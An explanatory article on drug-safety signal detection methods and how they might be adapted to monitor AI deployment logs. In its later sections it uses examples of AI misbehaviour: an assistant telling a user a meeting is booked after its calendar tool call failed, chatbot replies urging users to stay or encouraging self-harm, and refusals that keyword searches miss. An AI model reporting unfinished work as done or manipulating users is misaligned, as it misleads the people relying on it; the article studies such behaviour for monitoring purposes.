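The self-controlled case series uses only patients who had the event. *Use of the self-controlled case series method beyond vaccine safety* traces the method to vaccine research in the mid-1990s. It became widely known through studies of whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. When nearly every child receives a vaccine, the few who don't may differ from the rest in many ways, and the method avoids comparing the two groups.

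For each patient, the model has a personal daily rate of events, λ, and multiplies it by r on days when the drug could have an effect. Anna's expected number of events is 90λr on drug X and 275λ off it. The share of her events that should fall on days with the drug is:

90λr / (90λr + 275λ) = 90r / (90r + 275)

The personal rate λ cancels out, and so does the effect of anything about Anna that stays constant, such as her genes or a chronic illness, even if nobody recorded it. If the drug does nothing (r = 1), about 25% of her events should fall on days with the drug. If it triples the rate, the share should be about 50%. The analyst chooses the r that best fits the timing of all patients' events. With 100 patients like Anna who had one event each, 40 of them on the drug, the estimate is (40/90) / (60/275), or about 2. Patients age during the study, so the full model adds a multiplier for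 each age group.

Analysts can leave out patients without events because they carry no information about when events happen, and this saves a lot of computing. A related design, the self-controlled cohort, keeps everyone who took the drug and compares their event rate during or after treatment with their rate before it.

In *Methods for drug safety signal detection using routinely collected observational electronic health care data*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2022) reviewed 101 studies and found that the case series suits drugs people take intermittently and events that start suddenly. Someone who takes a drug every day has no days without it for comparison, and a disease that develops over years has no clear starting date. The case series also needs accurate dates.

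An event can also affect whether a patient gets the drug later. If doctors postpone a vaccination whenever a child is ill, illness will be unusually rare in the weeks just before vaccination, and comparing against those weeks would make the vaccine look harmful. *Tree-temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* therefore recommends placing the control period entirely after the exposure where possible. But the control period then has to start after the vaccine's effect has worn off, and the longer researchers follow people, the more their lives change in other ways.

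### When the event comes before the drug

A drug and an event can occur together because doctors prescribe the drug for that event or its early symptoms. Pharmacologists call this protopathic bias, a form of reverse causation. The same bias could appear in an AI log if, for example, a company switched on a stricter setting for customers whose conversations had already gone wrong.

Schuemie's filter for this problem is called LEOPARD (longitudinal evaluation of observational profiles of adverse events related to drugs). For each suspicious pair, the analyst counts how many patients started the drug shortly before the event and how many started it shortly after. If more started it after, the analyst attributes the association to the drug being used to treat the event. For heart attacks, the European project EU-ADR, which searched health records from several countries, counted patients who started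 the drug within 25 days before or after the event, according to *Drug-Induced Acute Myocardial Infarction*.

Whether a drug-event pair is discarded depends on how large an increase in prescriptions after the event the analyst requires. *Enhancing antidepressant safety surveillance* reports 54 prescriptions of amitriptyline in the 12 weeks before patients first had myoclonus (sudden muscle jerks) and 65 in the 12 weeks after. If prescriptions were equally likely in both periods, a split at least this uneven towards the later period would occur about 18% of the time. The pair is therefore kept at the common 5% significance level, but it would be discarded at the 50% level set in *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs. The 50% level removes more false leads, but it will also discard, by chance, close to half of the pairs for which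 prescriptions are really equally likely before and after.

LEOPARD can also discard a drug that is dangerous. A heart attack leads to many new prescriptions, and one of those drugs might cause heart attacks in some patients. The EU-ADR analysis eliminated every drug that the filter flagged, so it would have eliminated that one. The filter can miss reverse causation as well. If doctors treat the indigestion that precedes a diagnosis of stomach cancer, most of the prescriptions come before the recorded diagnosis, just as they would if the drug had caused the cancer.

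Sequence symmetry analysis, which Hallas developed in 1996, screens for side effects by comparing how many patients started a drug before an event with how many started it after. Starting a second drug often stands in for the event, as starting an antidepressant does for depression. If 300 patients started a heart drug before an antidepressant and 200 started them in the opposite order, the ratio is 1.5. Trends in prescribing can produce a ratio above 1 without any side effect. Arnaud and colleagues explain that Hallas corrected for this by dividing by the ratio that the trends alone would produce. If antidepressants were becoming more popular and the trends alone would give 1.2, the corrected ratio would be 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

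### Adjusting for differences between patients

Comparing patients with themselves removes constant differences, but many screening methods still compare one patient with another. For these, the simplest adjustment is stratification. The analyst calculates E separately within groups of similar patients and adds the results. Consider 10,000 patients, of whom 4,000 are old and 6,000 young. Event Y affects 10% of the old and 1% of the young, and drug X has no effect on it:

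| | Patients | On drug X | Event Y | Both (O) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| **Young** | 6,000 | 200 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| **All, without groups** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 460 | 82 | 46 |

If the expected count is calculated without separating people by age, O/E is 82/46, or 1.8, because older people both take the drug and have the event more often. The expected counts for the two age groups add up to 82, which makes the ratio 1.

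Suling and Pigeot warn that repeatedly dividing patients by sex, region, year and illness leaves few events in each group and makes the results unstable. Adding up the expected counts avoids unstable ratios for single groups, but very small groups can still hide a drug's harm. If a group contains one patient, who took the drug and had the event, its expected count is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, the same as its observed count. The more groups like this there are, the closer O/E comes to 1.

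A propensity score condenses many characteristics into one number, the estimated probability that a patient would receive the drug given their earlier health records. Analysts can then group patients by score instead of by every characteristic separately. Schneeweiss and colleagues devised the high-dimensional propensity score to choose the characteristics automatically. Their program collects the most frequent codes for diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions, ranks them by how strongly they are associated with both the drug and the event, and uses several hundred of them to estimate the score.

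This works best when the comparison group takes another drug for the same illness, because doctors had a similar reason to treat both groups. Someone has to choose that drug, and Coste and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the choice was good. Because the ranking of codes depends on the event as well as the drug, a broad screen of 1,000 drugs and 1,000 events could require a million separate models. Arnaud and colleagues add that such cohort studies need very large databases to detect rare events. A score can only balance factors that are in the record or reflected in its codes, so differences in smoking may still distort the comparison.

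A regression model can handle many drugs at once. It predicts the event from all of a patient's drugs and characteristics, with a coefficient for the separate contribution of each. With thousands of coefficients, some would be large by chance, so shrinkage regression pulls them towards zero. One version, the lasso, sets many of them to exactly zero. An analyst could get an expected count from such a model by setting the coefficient of drug X to zero and adding up the predicted probabilities for everyone who took it.

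The benefit is clearest when patients take two drugs together. Suppose drug V raises the risk of an event from 1% to 10%, while drug X has no effect. In a database of 10,000 people, 1,000 take each drug, and 900 take both. Users of X would have 91 events against an expected 19, a ratio of 4.8. The people who take only one drug show which is responsible, since 10 of the 100 who take only V have the event, compared with 1 of the 100 who take only X. If everyone who took either drug took both, no statistical adjustment could separate their effects.

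In *Large-scale regression-based pattern discovery*, Caster, Norén and colleagues (2010) tried shrinkage regression on the World Health Organization's spontaneous reports. The regression removed some false alarms caused by other drugs and revealed some associations that other drugs had hidden. It found some established side effects earlier than the simple table did, but others later. The researchers considered its coefficients harder to trace back to the data and recommended running it alongside the tables.

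More recent work with health records supports using several methods together. Dijkstra, Schink and colleagues (2024), in *A discovery and verification approach to pharmacovigilance using electronic healthcare data*, screened German insurance claims for side effects of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The IC and Schuemie's LGPS ranked the 3,795 diagnosis codes similarly, while the lasso and a random forest, a machine-learning method, gave quite different rankings. Acute cystitis, a bladder infection, ranked in the top 2% under every method except the lasso, where it fell outside the top 10%. The lasso can adjust for other characteristics, but Dijkstra and colleagues regard it as weaker than the IC at ruling out a drug that patients merely take alongside the one causing the side effect. The lasso may therefore have removed a false lead or missed a side effect when it ranked cystitis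 lower.

They combined the methods by adding up each diagnosis's ranks, so a diagnosis that every method ranked fairly high could beat one that two methods ranked first and another ranked last. A committee of specialists then chose four possible new reactions, including cystitis, for a separate study with a comparison drug and fuller adjustment for confounding. Dijkstra and colleagues consider such a study too slow to run for every pair that a screen produces.

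## How reliable is the method in drug safety?

Because follow-up studies are slow, it matters how often a screen's flags are right. Researchers measure this by running a method on drug-event pairs for which they think they already know whether the drug causes the event. Pairs in which it does are called positive controls, and pairs in which it does not are called negative controls. A good method should give the positive controls higher scores than the negative controls.

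The usual summary of such a test is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive control scores higher than a randomly chosen negative control, so a perfect method has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms an analyst would get at a particular threshold.

### Tests on health records

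The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a project of the FDA and the drug industry, tested eight methods on databases covering about 130 million patients, using nine positive and 44 negative controls. Suling and Pigeot report that a cohort study with high-dimensional propensity scores ranked the pairs best. Temporal pattern discovery, which compares the time after a prescription with the time before it, came second, and the self-controlled case series came third. Measures designed for spontaneous reports were among the weakest. But with only nine positive controls, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain.

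The European project EU-ADR ranked the methods differently. *Using electronic health care records for drug safety signal detection* (Schuemie, Coloma and colleagues, 2012) compared ten methods on the records of more than 20 million people in three countries. Schuemie's LGPS and a case-control design both reached the highest AUC, 0.83, when combined with LEOPARD, the filter for reverse causation. The other methods scored nearly as high. LEOPARD improved the results overall but discarded several known side effects.

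OMOP then ran a larger experiment, which Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2013) describe in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*. It used 165 positive and 234 negative controls for four events: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The researchers tested seven methods on five American databases, with 1,318 combinations of settings in all. For every event in every database, a method that compares patients with themselves did best, with AUCs from 0.76 to 1.00. Disproportionality analysis, LGPS and the case-control design often had AUCs close to 0.5.

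Two methods that had come first in Europe were barely better than guessing in the United States. When researchers repeated the American experiment in European databases, self-controlled methods did best there too. Differences in test pairs and settings therefore probably explain more of the disagreement than differences in patients.

The top AUCs in the American experiment are somewhat inflated. Madigan and colleagues used the known answers to pick the best settings for each database and event, which the user of a real screen could not do. Using one fixed setting everywhere usually lowered the AUC of the self-controlled cohort by no more than 0.10. They also left out pairs with too little data to reveal a 25% increase in risk, which would exclude many of the rare side effects that screening is meant to find.

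Lavallee and colleagues tested temporal pattern discovery on a rare event, muscle breakdown (rhabdomyolysis), using five statins as positive controls and 55 negative controls. The 360-day window described in the last section had the best AUC, 0.666, but it flagged half of the negative controls along with four of the five statins. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 drugs caused a rare event, a screen would flag about 8 of them and 495 of the others. With only five positive controls, each one changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

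A more recent evaluation, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, tested the method on common antibiotics in British primary care records. Antibiotics suit the design because people take them for short periods. Among pairs with enough events, the method correctly classified 57% of the positive controls and 77% of the negative ones. At those rates, if 5% of the pairs in a screen were real, about one flag in nine would be correct. Comparing each antibiotic with another drug for similar illnesses dealt with confounding by the illness but reduced the share of known side effects detected.

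Even a correct flag may not reveal anything new. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a screen of four drugs using data from nine American health plans and two methods, one of them DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker. The screen produced 71 flags, some of them for overlapping definitions of the same diagnosis. On a first review, most were known side effects or the result of confounding.

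Much of the evidence on health records also comes from a few projects. Coste and colleagues found 25 papers that assessed the performance of such methods, and 15 of them used data from just three.

### Tests on spontaneous reports

The IMI PROTECT finding mentioned earlier, that the threshold often matters more than the formula, came from a large test on spontaneous reports. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) compared 15 screening rules built from five disproportionality measures. The researchers ran the rules every month on 220 products in seven databases, four of which belonged to drug companies, and checked the flags against a list of known reactions. Changing the threshold made a large difference, but no measure outperformed the others once the thresholds were comparable. A rule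 that beat another in one database generally did so in the others, but accuracy varied so much between databases that the researchers advise each operator to test the rules on its own data.

The share of correct flags fell for every rule as a product got older, presumably because real reactions tend to pass the threshold early, so the pairs that reach it later are mostly unrelated.

According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, IMI PROTECT also found that separate ratios for each age group and country worked better than stratification, which adds up the groups' expected counts to give a single ratio. A single ratio can hide an effect that only some patients have. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, give the example of hepatitis in patients taking the antibiotic ceftriaxone. VigiBase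 held 297 such reports, fewer than the 350 expected. Among patients over 85, however, there were 31 reports, compared with 13 expected. Hepatitis is now on the drug's label.

Tests on known side effects can overstate how well any formula detects unknown ones, because doctors look for a side effect and report it more often once regulators have warned about it. In *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2014) found that spontaneous reports outperformed health records when all the data were used. With only data from before regulators had acted, the results changed in ways that depended on the type of data and the reaction. The earlier data give a fairer test, because a screen is supposed to detect side effects before anyone knows about them.

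Machine learning may do better than disproportionality analysis. Duru, Ezeja and colleagues, in *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, reviewed 12 studies published up to the end of 2025, and machine learning did better in nine of them. Its AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 1.0, compared with 0.46 to 0.69 for the traditional measures. In one study, a gradient boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees) had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.55 for disproportionality analysis.

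These models can use information beyond the four cells, and Duru and colleagues report that this improved the results. But such models usually learn from pairs with known answers, which the owner of an AI log would not have at first. The ranges also overlap, and an AUC of 1.0 may reflect a small or easy test set. A model could also learn which drugs and events already have a bad reputation, which would help it detect known side effects but not new ones.

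### Measuring the error with negative controls

Negative controls can also show how far a method's estimates are from the truth. If a drug has no effect on an event, the true ratio is 1, so any consistent departure from 1 is an error.

Madigan and colleagues accepted a pair as a negative control only if the event appeared nowhere on the drug's American label, a standard textbook on drug-induced disease did not list the drug as a cause, and no sufficiently large study suggested a link. A positive control needed a warning on the label, an entry in the textbook and no large study that contradicted the link. A negative control chosen this way could still be an undiscovered side effect.

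A 95% interval should contain 1 for about 95% of negative controls. In the American experiment, the intervals did so for an average of 76% of negative controls with the self-controlled case series, 63% with the case-control design, and less than 50% with each of the other five methods. For three of the four events, the intervals from disproportionality analysis in the largest database, which covered 46.5 million people, contained 1 for only 9% of negative controls.

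A larger database didn't help because these intervals allow only for chance. They get narrower as records accumulate, while errors from confounding and wrong diagnosis codes stay the same size. For liver injury in that database, the errors in the disproportionality estimates nearly cancelled out, but a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. Such errors are another reason to use a stricter threshold when the counts are very large, as they would be in many AI logs.

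Empirical calibration uses the errors on negative controls to correct the result for a new pair. It works like this:

1. Run the method on many negative controls and take the natural logarithm of each ratio. The true value is 0.
2. Estimate the mean (m) and standard deviation (s) of the errors, after allowing for chance.
3. For a new pair with ratio R, whose logarithm has a standard error of SE from chance alone, calculate z = (ln R − m) / √(s² + SE²).
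4. Find the probability of a value at least that far from zero under the standard normal curve. This is the calibrated p-value.

Madigan and colleagues begin their paper with a study of Tennessee Medicaid patients in which the rate of cardiovascular death was 2.49 times as high with the antibiotic azithromycin as with amoxicillin (95% interval 1.38 to 4.50, p = 0.002). As a hypothetical example, if the same analysis of harmless drugs had errors in the natural log of the ratio with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its ratios would be about 22% too high on average. About a third of the time, systematic error alone would put a harmless drug's ratio below 0.8 or above 1.8. Allowing for this error would reduce azithromycin's z-value from 3.0 to 1.4 and raise the p-value to about 0.16, so the apparent danger would be well within the usual error of the analysis.

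Calibration assumes that the new pair has the same sort of error as the negative controls. If doctors choose azithromycin for sicker patients but prescribe the control drugs to people in average health, the correction will be too small. Calibration also misses more real effects because it requires stronger evidence. Negative controls alone can't show how many it misses, and known side effects are hard to use for this because their true size is usually uncertain. Lavallee and colleagues suggest using synthetic positive controls, which researchers can make by adding simulated events to the records of a harmless drug until it has, for example, twice its real number of events.

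*Predicting Risk from OHDSI* (Hripcsak, 2019) gives an idea of how much these practices could matter. Among 29,982 published estimates of drug effects and similar associations, 85% had a p-value below 0.05. OHDSI, the research network that grew out of OMOP, tested a large set of comparisons together, and only 11% had a calibrated p-value below 0.05. Calibration can't account for the whole gap, because researchers mostly study pairs they already suspect and journals prefer positive findings.

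### How the expected count goes wrong

Negative controls measure the size of a method's errors but don't identify their causes. Fusaroli and colleagues traced the causes of errors for particular pairs in VigiBase, after removing suspected duplicates. The next table gives some of their cases, with the observed count before the expected count.

| Drug and event | All reports | What the researchers changed | After the change |
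|---|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine, muscle breakdown (2003) | 15 and 23 | Removed reports of muscle breakdown under statins | 14 and 6 |
| Docetaxel, loss of pleasure | 886 and 101 | Removed a cluster of near-identical reports | 67 and 97 |
| Insulin, stroke | 167 and 114 | Kept only reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment | 81 and 166 |
| Finasteride, breast cancer | 59 and 47 | Kept only reports about men | 47 and 1 |
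| Tisagenlecleucel, respiratory infection | 3 and 2 | Added related terms, such as pneumonia | 109 and 83 |

For example, masking delayed the signal for venlafaxine, an antidepressant. Statins account for 43% of all reports of muscle breakdown in VigiBase, which raises the expected count for every other drug. With those reports included, venlafaxine didn't stand out until 2010, seven years later than it did without them.

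Conversely, unrelated reports can raise the ratio. In the invented database from the first section, drug X had 25 reports of event Y against an expected 10. Adding 10,000 reports that mention neither drug X nor event Y, perhaps from a mass vaccination campaign, would lower the expected count to 200 × 500 / 20,000 = 5 and double the ratio from 2.5 to 5.

Publicity mainly affects the observed count. Up to 1998, VigiBase contained one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against an expected 0.03. That year a fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed a link, and in 1999 the count was 42, against an expected 0.4. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionately common. Pharmacologists call this stimulated reporting or notoriety bias. Shrinkage does not correct for it, because with 42 reports the ratio stays high even after shrinkage. Plotting the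 ratio over time alongside the dates of news stories and official warnings is more useful.

A lawsuit can distort the counts. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that the reports of loss of pleasure with docetaxel, a cancer drug, probably came from one court case. About 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, and most had arrived in 2018 and 2019. That combination of complaints appeared only six other times in the whole database. The statistics treat the 886 reports as separate pieces of evidence, and removing ordinary duplicates would not solve the problem if each report concerned a different patient.

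The way reports are coded can change both the observed and the expected count. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder. VigiBase had 1,707 reports listing that disorder as an event under the drug, against an expected 0.6, probably because some of the people entering the reports had recorded the reason for treatment as a side effect. The choice of terms can also determine whether an excess appears. With tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, the excess of respiratory infections appeared only when the researchers used a broader group of terms. With the psoriasis drug efalizumab, a broad group of nerve disorders hid an excess of one specific type, which had 10 reports against an expected 2.

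Coding systems also change. In October 2015, American health care providers replaced a list of about 14,000 diagnosis codes with one of about 68,000. An analyst who bases an expected count on data from before the change has to match the old codes to the new ones, and an imperfect match can look like a rise or fall in disease.

### Monitoring one pair over time

Once a screen or an earlier study has raised a suspicion, regulators may follow that one drug-event pair as new data arrive. Repeating an ordinary test every week would make a false alarm too likely. If a drug is harmless and an analyst tests the growing data ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 20%.

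Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows for repeated looks. It compares two hypotheses: that events occur at the expected rate, and that they occur at r times that rate. With O events so far and an expected count of E, the test statistic is:

LLR = O × ln r − (r − 1) × E

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the data fit the second hypothesis than the first. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling (r = 2), monitoring stops with an alarm when the LLR rises to about 2.8 and with an all-clear when it falls to about −1.6. When E reaches 10, for example, 19 or more events raise an alarm and 12 or fewer give an all-clear. If the count is between 13 and 18, the regulator keeps collecting data.

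The SPRT needs a value of r in advance, which nobody has for an unknown risk. Kulldorff and colleagues' MaxSPRT instead uses the value of r that best fits the data, which is O/E when there are more events than expected. The statistic becomes O × ln(O/E) − (O − E), or 3.2 for 19 events against an expected 10. Statisticians calculate the alarm limit numerically to account for fitting r to the data.

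Suling and Pigeot describe a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of data from about eight million members of American health plans. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two negative controls. In another study, an SPRT detected a rise in intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, after 2,589 doses of a rotavirus vaccine. The researchers already knew about these risks, so the results show that the tests can work but not how often they would find unknown risks.

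Both tests treat E as a known number, although it usually comes from historical data. If the history contains few events, E is itself uncertain, and ignoring that makes an alarm look more convincing than it is. The conditional MaxSPRT of Li and colleagues therefore treats the history and the new data as two samples. It asks whether one shared rate could explain both. With c historical events and k new ones, the statistic is:

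LLR = c × ln(historical rate / shared rate) + k × ln(new rate / shared rate)

For the same 19 events against an expected 10, the statistic falls from 3.2 to 2.8 if the expected count comes from 100 historical events. If it comes from only 10 historical events, the statistic is 1.4, which is much weaker evidence of a change. The last section described a similar problem in temporal pattern discovery, where the program treats a control ratio based on a few events as exact.

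The conditional test allows for chance in the baseline, but it can't separate the vaccine's effect from other common causes of a change in the rate, such as the season. Suppose a region has 1,200 cases of pneumonia a year, including 200 in December, and a fifth of its people receive a harmless vaccine at the end of November. A team using the yearly average of 100 cases a month would expect 20 cases among vaccinated people in December but see about 40. More years of history would only make the false alarm more convincing. Using past Decembers as the baseline would fix this, unless the current winter is unusual. The baseline year can be unusual too. Many people stayed away from hospitals in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, so rates from that year were a doubtful baseline for vaccines introduced around the end of it.

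A baseline from another database may be no better. Madigan and colleagues used five databases, with average ages ranging from 21 in one set of Medicaid records to 73 among retired people with Medicare. Using the retired people's heart attack rate as the baseline would make almost any drug look safe in the Medicaid group. Analysts can adjust for age and sex, but differences in how doctors diagnose and record an illness are harder to remove.

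### What the baseline assumes

These methods depend on the product staying the same, though the patients, doses and news coverage may change. A simvastatin tablet contains the same active substance today as it did twenty years ago, so an analyst can add up reports from the whole period. Flu vaccines are a partial exception, since manufacturers update them for new strains.

The events also need a stable vocabulary. Drug safety uses MedDRA, which specialists maintain, and staff follow set rules to translate each report into its terms. Errors still occur, as in the lanadelumab reports, but this system means that "rhabdomyolysis" refers to roughly the same condition in every country and year.

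The hardest condition to meet is a fair comparator. Fusaroli and colleagues explain that the comparison reports should reflect the risk in people as susceptible to the event as those who took the drug. Comparing insulin reports with the whole database can exaggerate a link to stroke, because diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. The same comparison can hide a link between finasteride and breast cancer, because most people who take finasteride are men, who rarely get breast cancer.

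Attempts to make the comparison fairer can also hide a real excess. Tisagenlecleucel had 70 reports of anaemia against an expected 23. When the researchers kept only reports about leukaemia patients, it had 33 against an expected 36. The leukaemia may have caused the first excess. But about a third of the remaining comparison reports concerned three other drugs associated with anaemia. Such reports raise the expected count, an effect called masking, which could equally explain why the excess disappeared.

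The cancer drug pembrolizumab is a clearer case, because doctors already know that it can damage the heart. It had 359 reports of heart failure, against an expected 152. Among serious reports alone, it had 261, fewer than the expected 291. Patients on the drug are often frail, so even their minor complaints tend to count as serious, which distorts the comparison.

The counts also treat every report equally, whereas a reviewer would give some reports more weight than others. Montelukast, an asthma drug, had 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight against an expected 37, so the method would not flag it at any threshold. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports. In four of them, the reaction cleared up after the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient took the drug again.

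Fusaroli and colleagues think that every disproportionality analysis realistically breaks at least one of its assumptions, but that an analysis can still be useful when the violations are small. They chose their examples to illustrate the problems, so the examples can't show how often violations are large enough to matter.

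## What would be counted in an AI log?

A deployment log can hold prompts, replies and settings. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists the model's written reasoning, the results of tool calls and error codes. Software records most settings automatically, but an analyst has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to detect them, and what to treat as one record.

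| Drug safety | AI log | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Setting (a model version, tool or task type) | A task type is more like an illness than a treatment |
| Medical event | Behaviour label | Someone must define the label and apply it |
| Patient | User, conversation or single reply | No unit is the obvious choice |
| MedDRA | Written definitions of the labels | No one maintains a shared dictionary |

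The model version is the setting most like a drug. The company chooses it and could assign it to users at random, which would remove most of the confounding found in drug data. A tool is less like a drug because the model often decides when to use it. If an assistant searches the web only for questions it is already likely to get wrong, searches will be associated with wrong answers without causing them. A task type is even less like a drug because it is the user's reason for coming to the system. Invented citations may be common in legal work, but the legal question brought the user to the system, as an illness brings a patient to a doctor.

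A pair can also consist of two behaviours, because the formula for E works for any two marks on a record. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight behaviours that might harm users psychologically, such as claiming emotions or urging a user to stay. In 6,237 replies from conversations with signs of delusion, a reply with one of these behaviours contained others 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as it would if the behaviours were independent. Some of that excess probably comes from overlapping definitions. "Claiming consciousness" includes a desire to go on existing, and "claiming emotions" includes personal desires, so one sentence could receive both labels, whereas a drug and a reaction seldom overlap in this way.

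### Choosing the unit

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting. The assistant calls the calendar tool in its second reply, and the call fails. In its fifth reply, it tells the user that the meeting is booked.

| One record is | Does it contain both the tool and the false claim? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call | No, the claim comes later | Leaves out what the user is told |
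| A turn (one reply) | No, they are in different replies | Misses delayed effects |
| A conversation | Yes | Long conversations have more chances to contain anything |
| A user | Yes, even if they had occurred months apart | Heavy users collect many labels |
| An organisation | Yes, like almost any other pair | Few records, each very large |

The unit also depends on what the software saved. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Some logging methods record whole runs, some record single calls to a model or tool, and others record messages between agents. They warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. For example, one program might log three attempts at a booking as three calls, and another might log them as one.

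Counting turns gives the most records, but turns from one conversation resemble each other. In the conversations that Akpinar and colleagues studied, a behaviour was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual in a reply if the previous reply contained it. The intervals in earlier sections assume independent records, so they would be too narrow for turns. If the 60 joint records in the first section's calendar example were turns in groups of six, they would amount to about ten independent records against an expected 3.3, and the lower limit of the IC would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users check and challenge replies, allows for this by using confidence intervals that treat each conversation as a group.

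Counting users creates a different problem, because heavy use by some people can inflate O/E. Suppose 9,000 people use an assistant once and 1,000 people use it 100 times each. A setting and an unrelated behaviour each occur in 1% of conversations. About 634 of the heavy users will encounter the setting at least once, compared with 90 of the light users, and the figures for the behaviour are the same. E is then 724 × 724 / 10,000, or 52, but about 403 users will have encountered both, so O/E is 7.7. Calculating E separately for heavy and light users would bring the ratio back to 1.

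### One script, 500 sessions

Automated use can distort the counts much faster than any single person. In the same log of 400,000 records, 10,000 involve the calendar tool and 800 carry the false-claim label, but this example assumes that only the expected 20 have both. A customer's script then runs 500 nearly identical sessions, and the assistant makes the same false claim about the calendar in each. O rises to 520 and E to 34, so O/E jumps from 1 to 15. Shrinkage has little effect on a count of 520, so the lower limit of the IC is about 3.8.

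The script can also mask other pairs. Suppose 20,000 records involve an email tool and 60 of them carry the label. Before the script ran, E was 40 and O/E was 1.5. The extra labels raise E to 65 and lower O/E to 0.9.

These 500 sessions act like duplicate reports, although they don't fit the usual definition. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) defines duplicates as several reports of the same event in the same patient at the same time. The sessions are separate events, and if each concerned a different person's appointment, 500 people may have missed a meeting. All 500 count toward the damage, but they are closer to one piece of evidence about whether the calendar tool generally leads to false claims. An analyst could show both the number of records and the number of accounts behind each pair.

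Repeats are harder to find in AI logs than in drug data. *Neurological adverse events associated with antidepressants* treats reports as duplicates if they match on seven fields, including age, country, event date and drug. Exact text matching would miss repeated prompts from a script that changes one name each time, and a limit of one record per account would still count a customer with many accounts more than once. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of evasion at the AI company Anthropic. Many accounts had used the same complex prompt structure to obtain sexual role-play, for example, and simple text matching would have missed some of the abuse. The company's system for studying usage, also called Clio, found these cases because it groups conversations by meaning.

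### Why a log has a denominator

Most public evidence about harm from AI comes from incident databases, which collect news stories and other reports of things going wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the AI Incident Database in October 2025. The paper explains that such counts can't measure risk unless we also know how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents anyone reports. For self-driving cars, it divides incidents by the miles that companies must report to California. No comparable figure was available for deepfakes, so it uses the "stars" programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with less weight for older stars. Stars measure programmers' interest, which may have little to do with the number of fake videos.

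Even the number of incidents is uncertain, because one entry can cover many cases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the same database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Their estimate of the cases of harm behind those entries rose at least five-thousandfold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composites, including one based on a company's statement about its users.

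A government reporting system would collect better details but would still lack a denominator. Several works recommend borrowing from drug safety to monitor AI, including *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which focuses on healthcare. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that such a system must specify who reports, what they report and to whom. Some laws already require reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues describe these laws as narrow. California's, for example, applies to only a few leading developers and covers events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system.

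A regulator could run a disproportionality analysis on such reports, but the comparison group would contain only other incidents. This problem made drug Z look safe in the first section. A log also contains the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so its owner can calculate how often a behaviour occurs under each setting.

That rate applies only to the conversations in the log. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, excluded business customers from their published usage figures. A log also doesn't show what happens after a conversation ends. If someone follows bad medical advice and falls ill, an incident report may mention the illness, but the log will usually contain only the advice.

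### Where the labels come from

The simplest way to label a log is to search for certain words. This works well for fixed messages such as "command not found", but less well for behaviour. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals in tests of AI agents with the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and the wording varies between model generations. With a word list, a new model could therefore have a low O/E for refusals only because it phrases them differently.

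A language model can instead read each record and answer a fixed question about it. Dubois and colleagues used one to sort agents' attempts at a task into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. Such classifiers can recognise refusals in unfamiliar wording. But they sometimes report content that isn't there, may favour long answers or answers from similar models, and need retesting whenever the underlying model changes.

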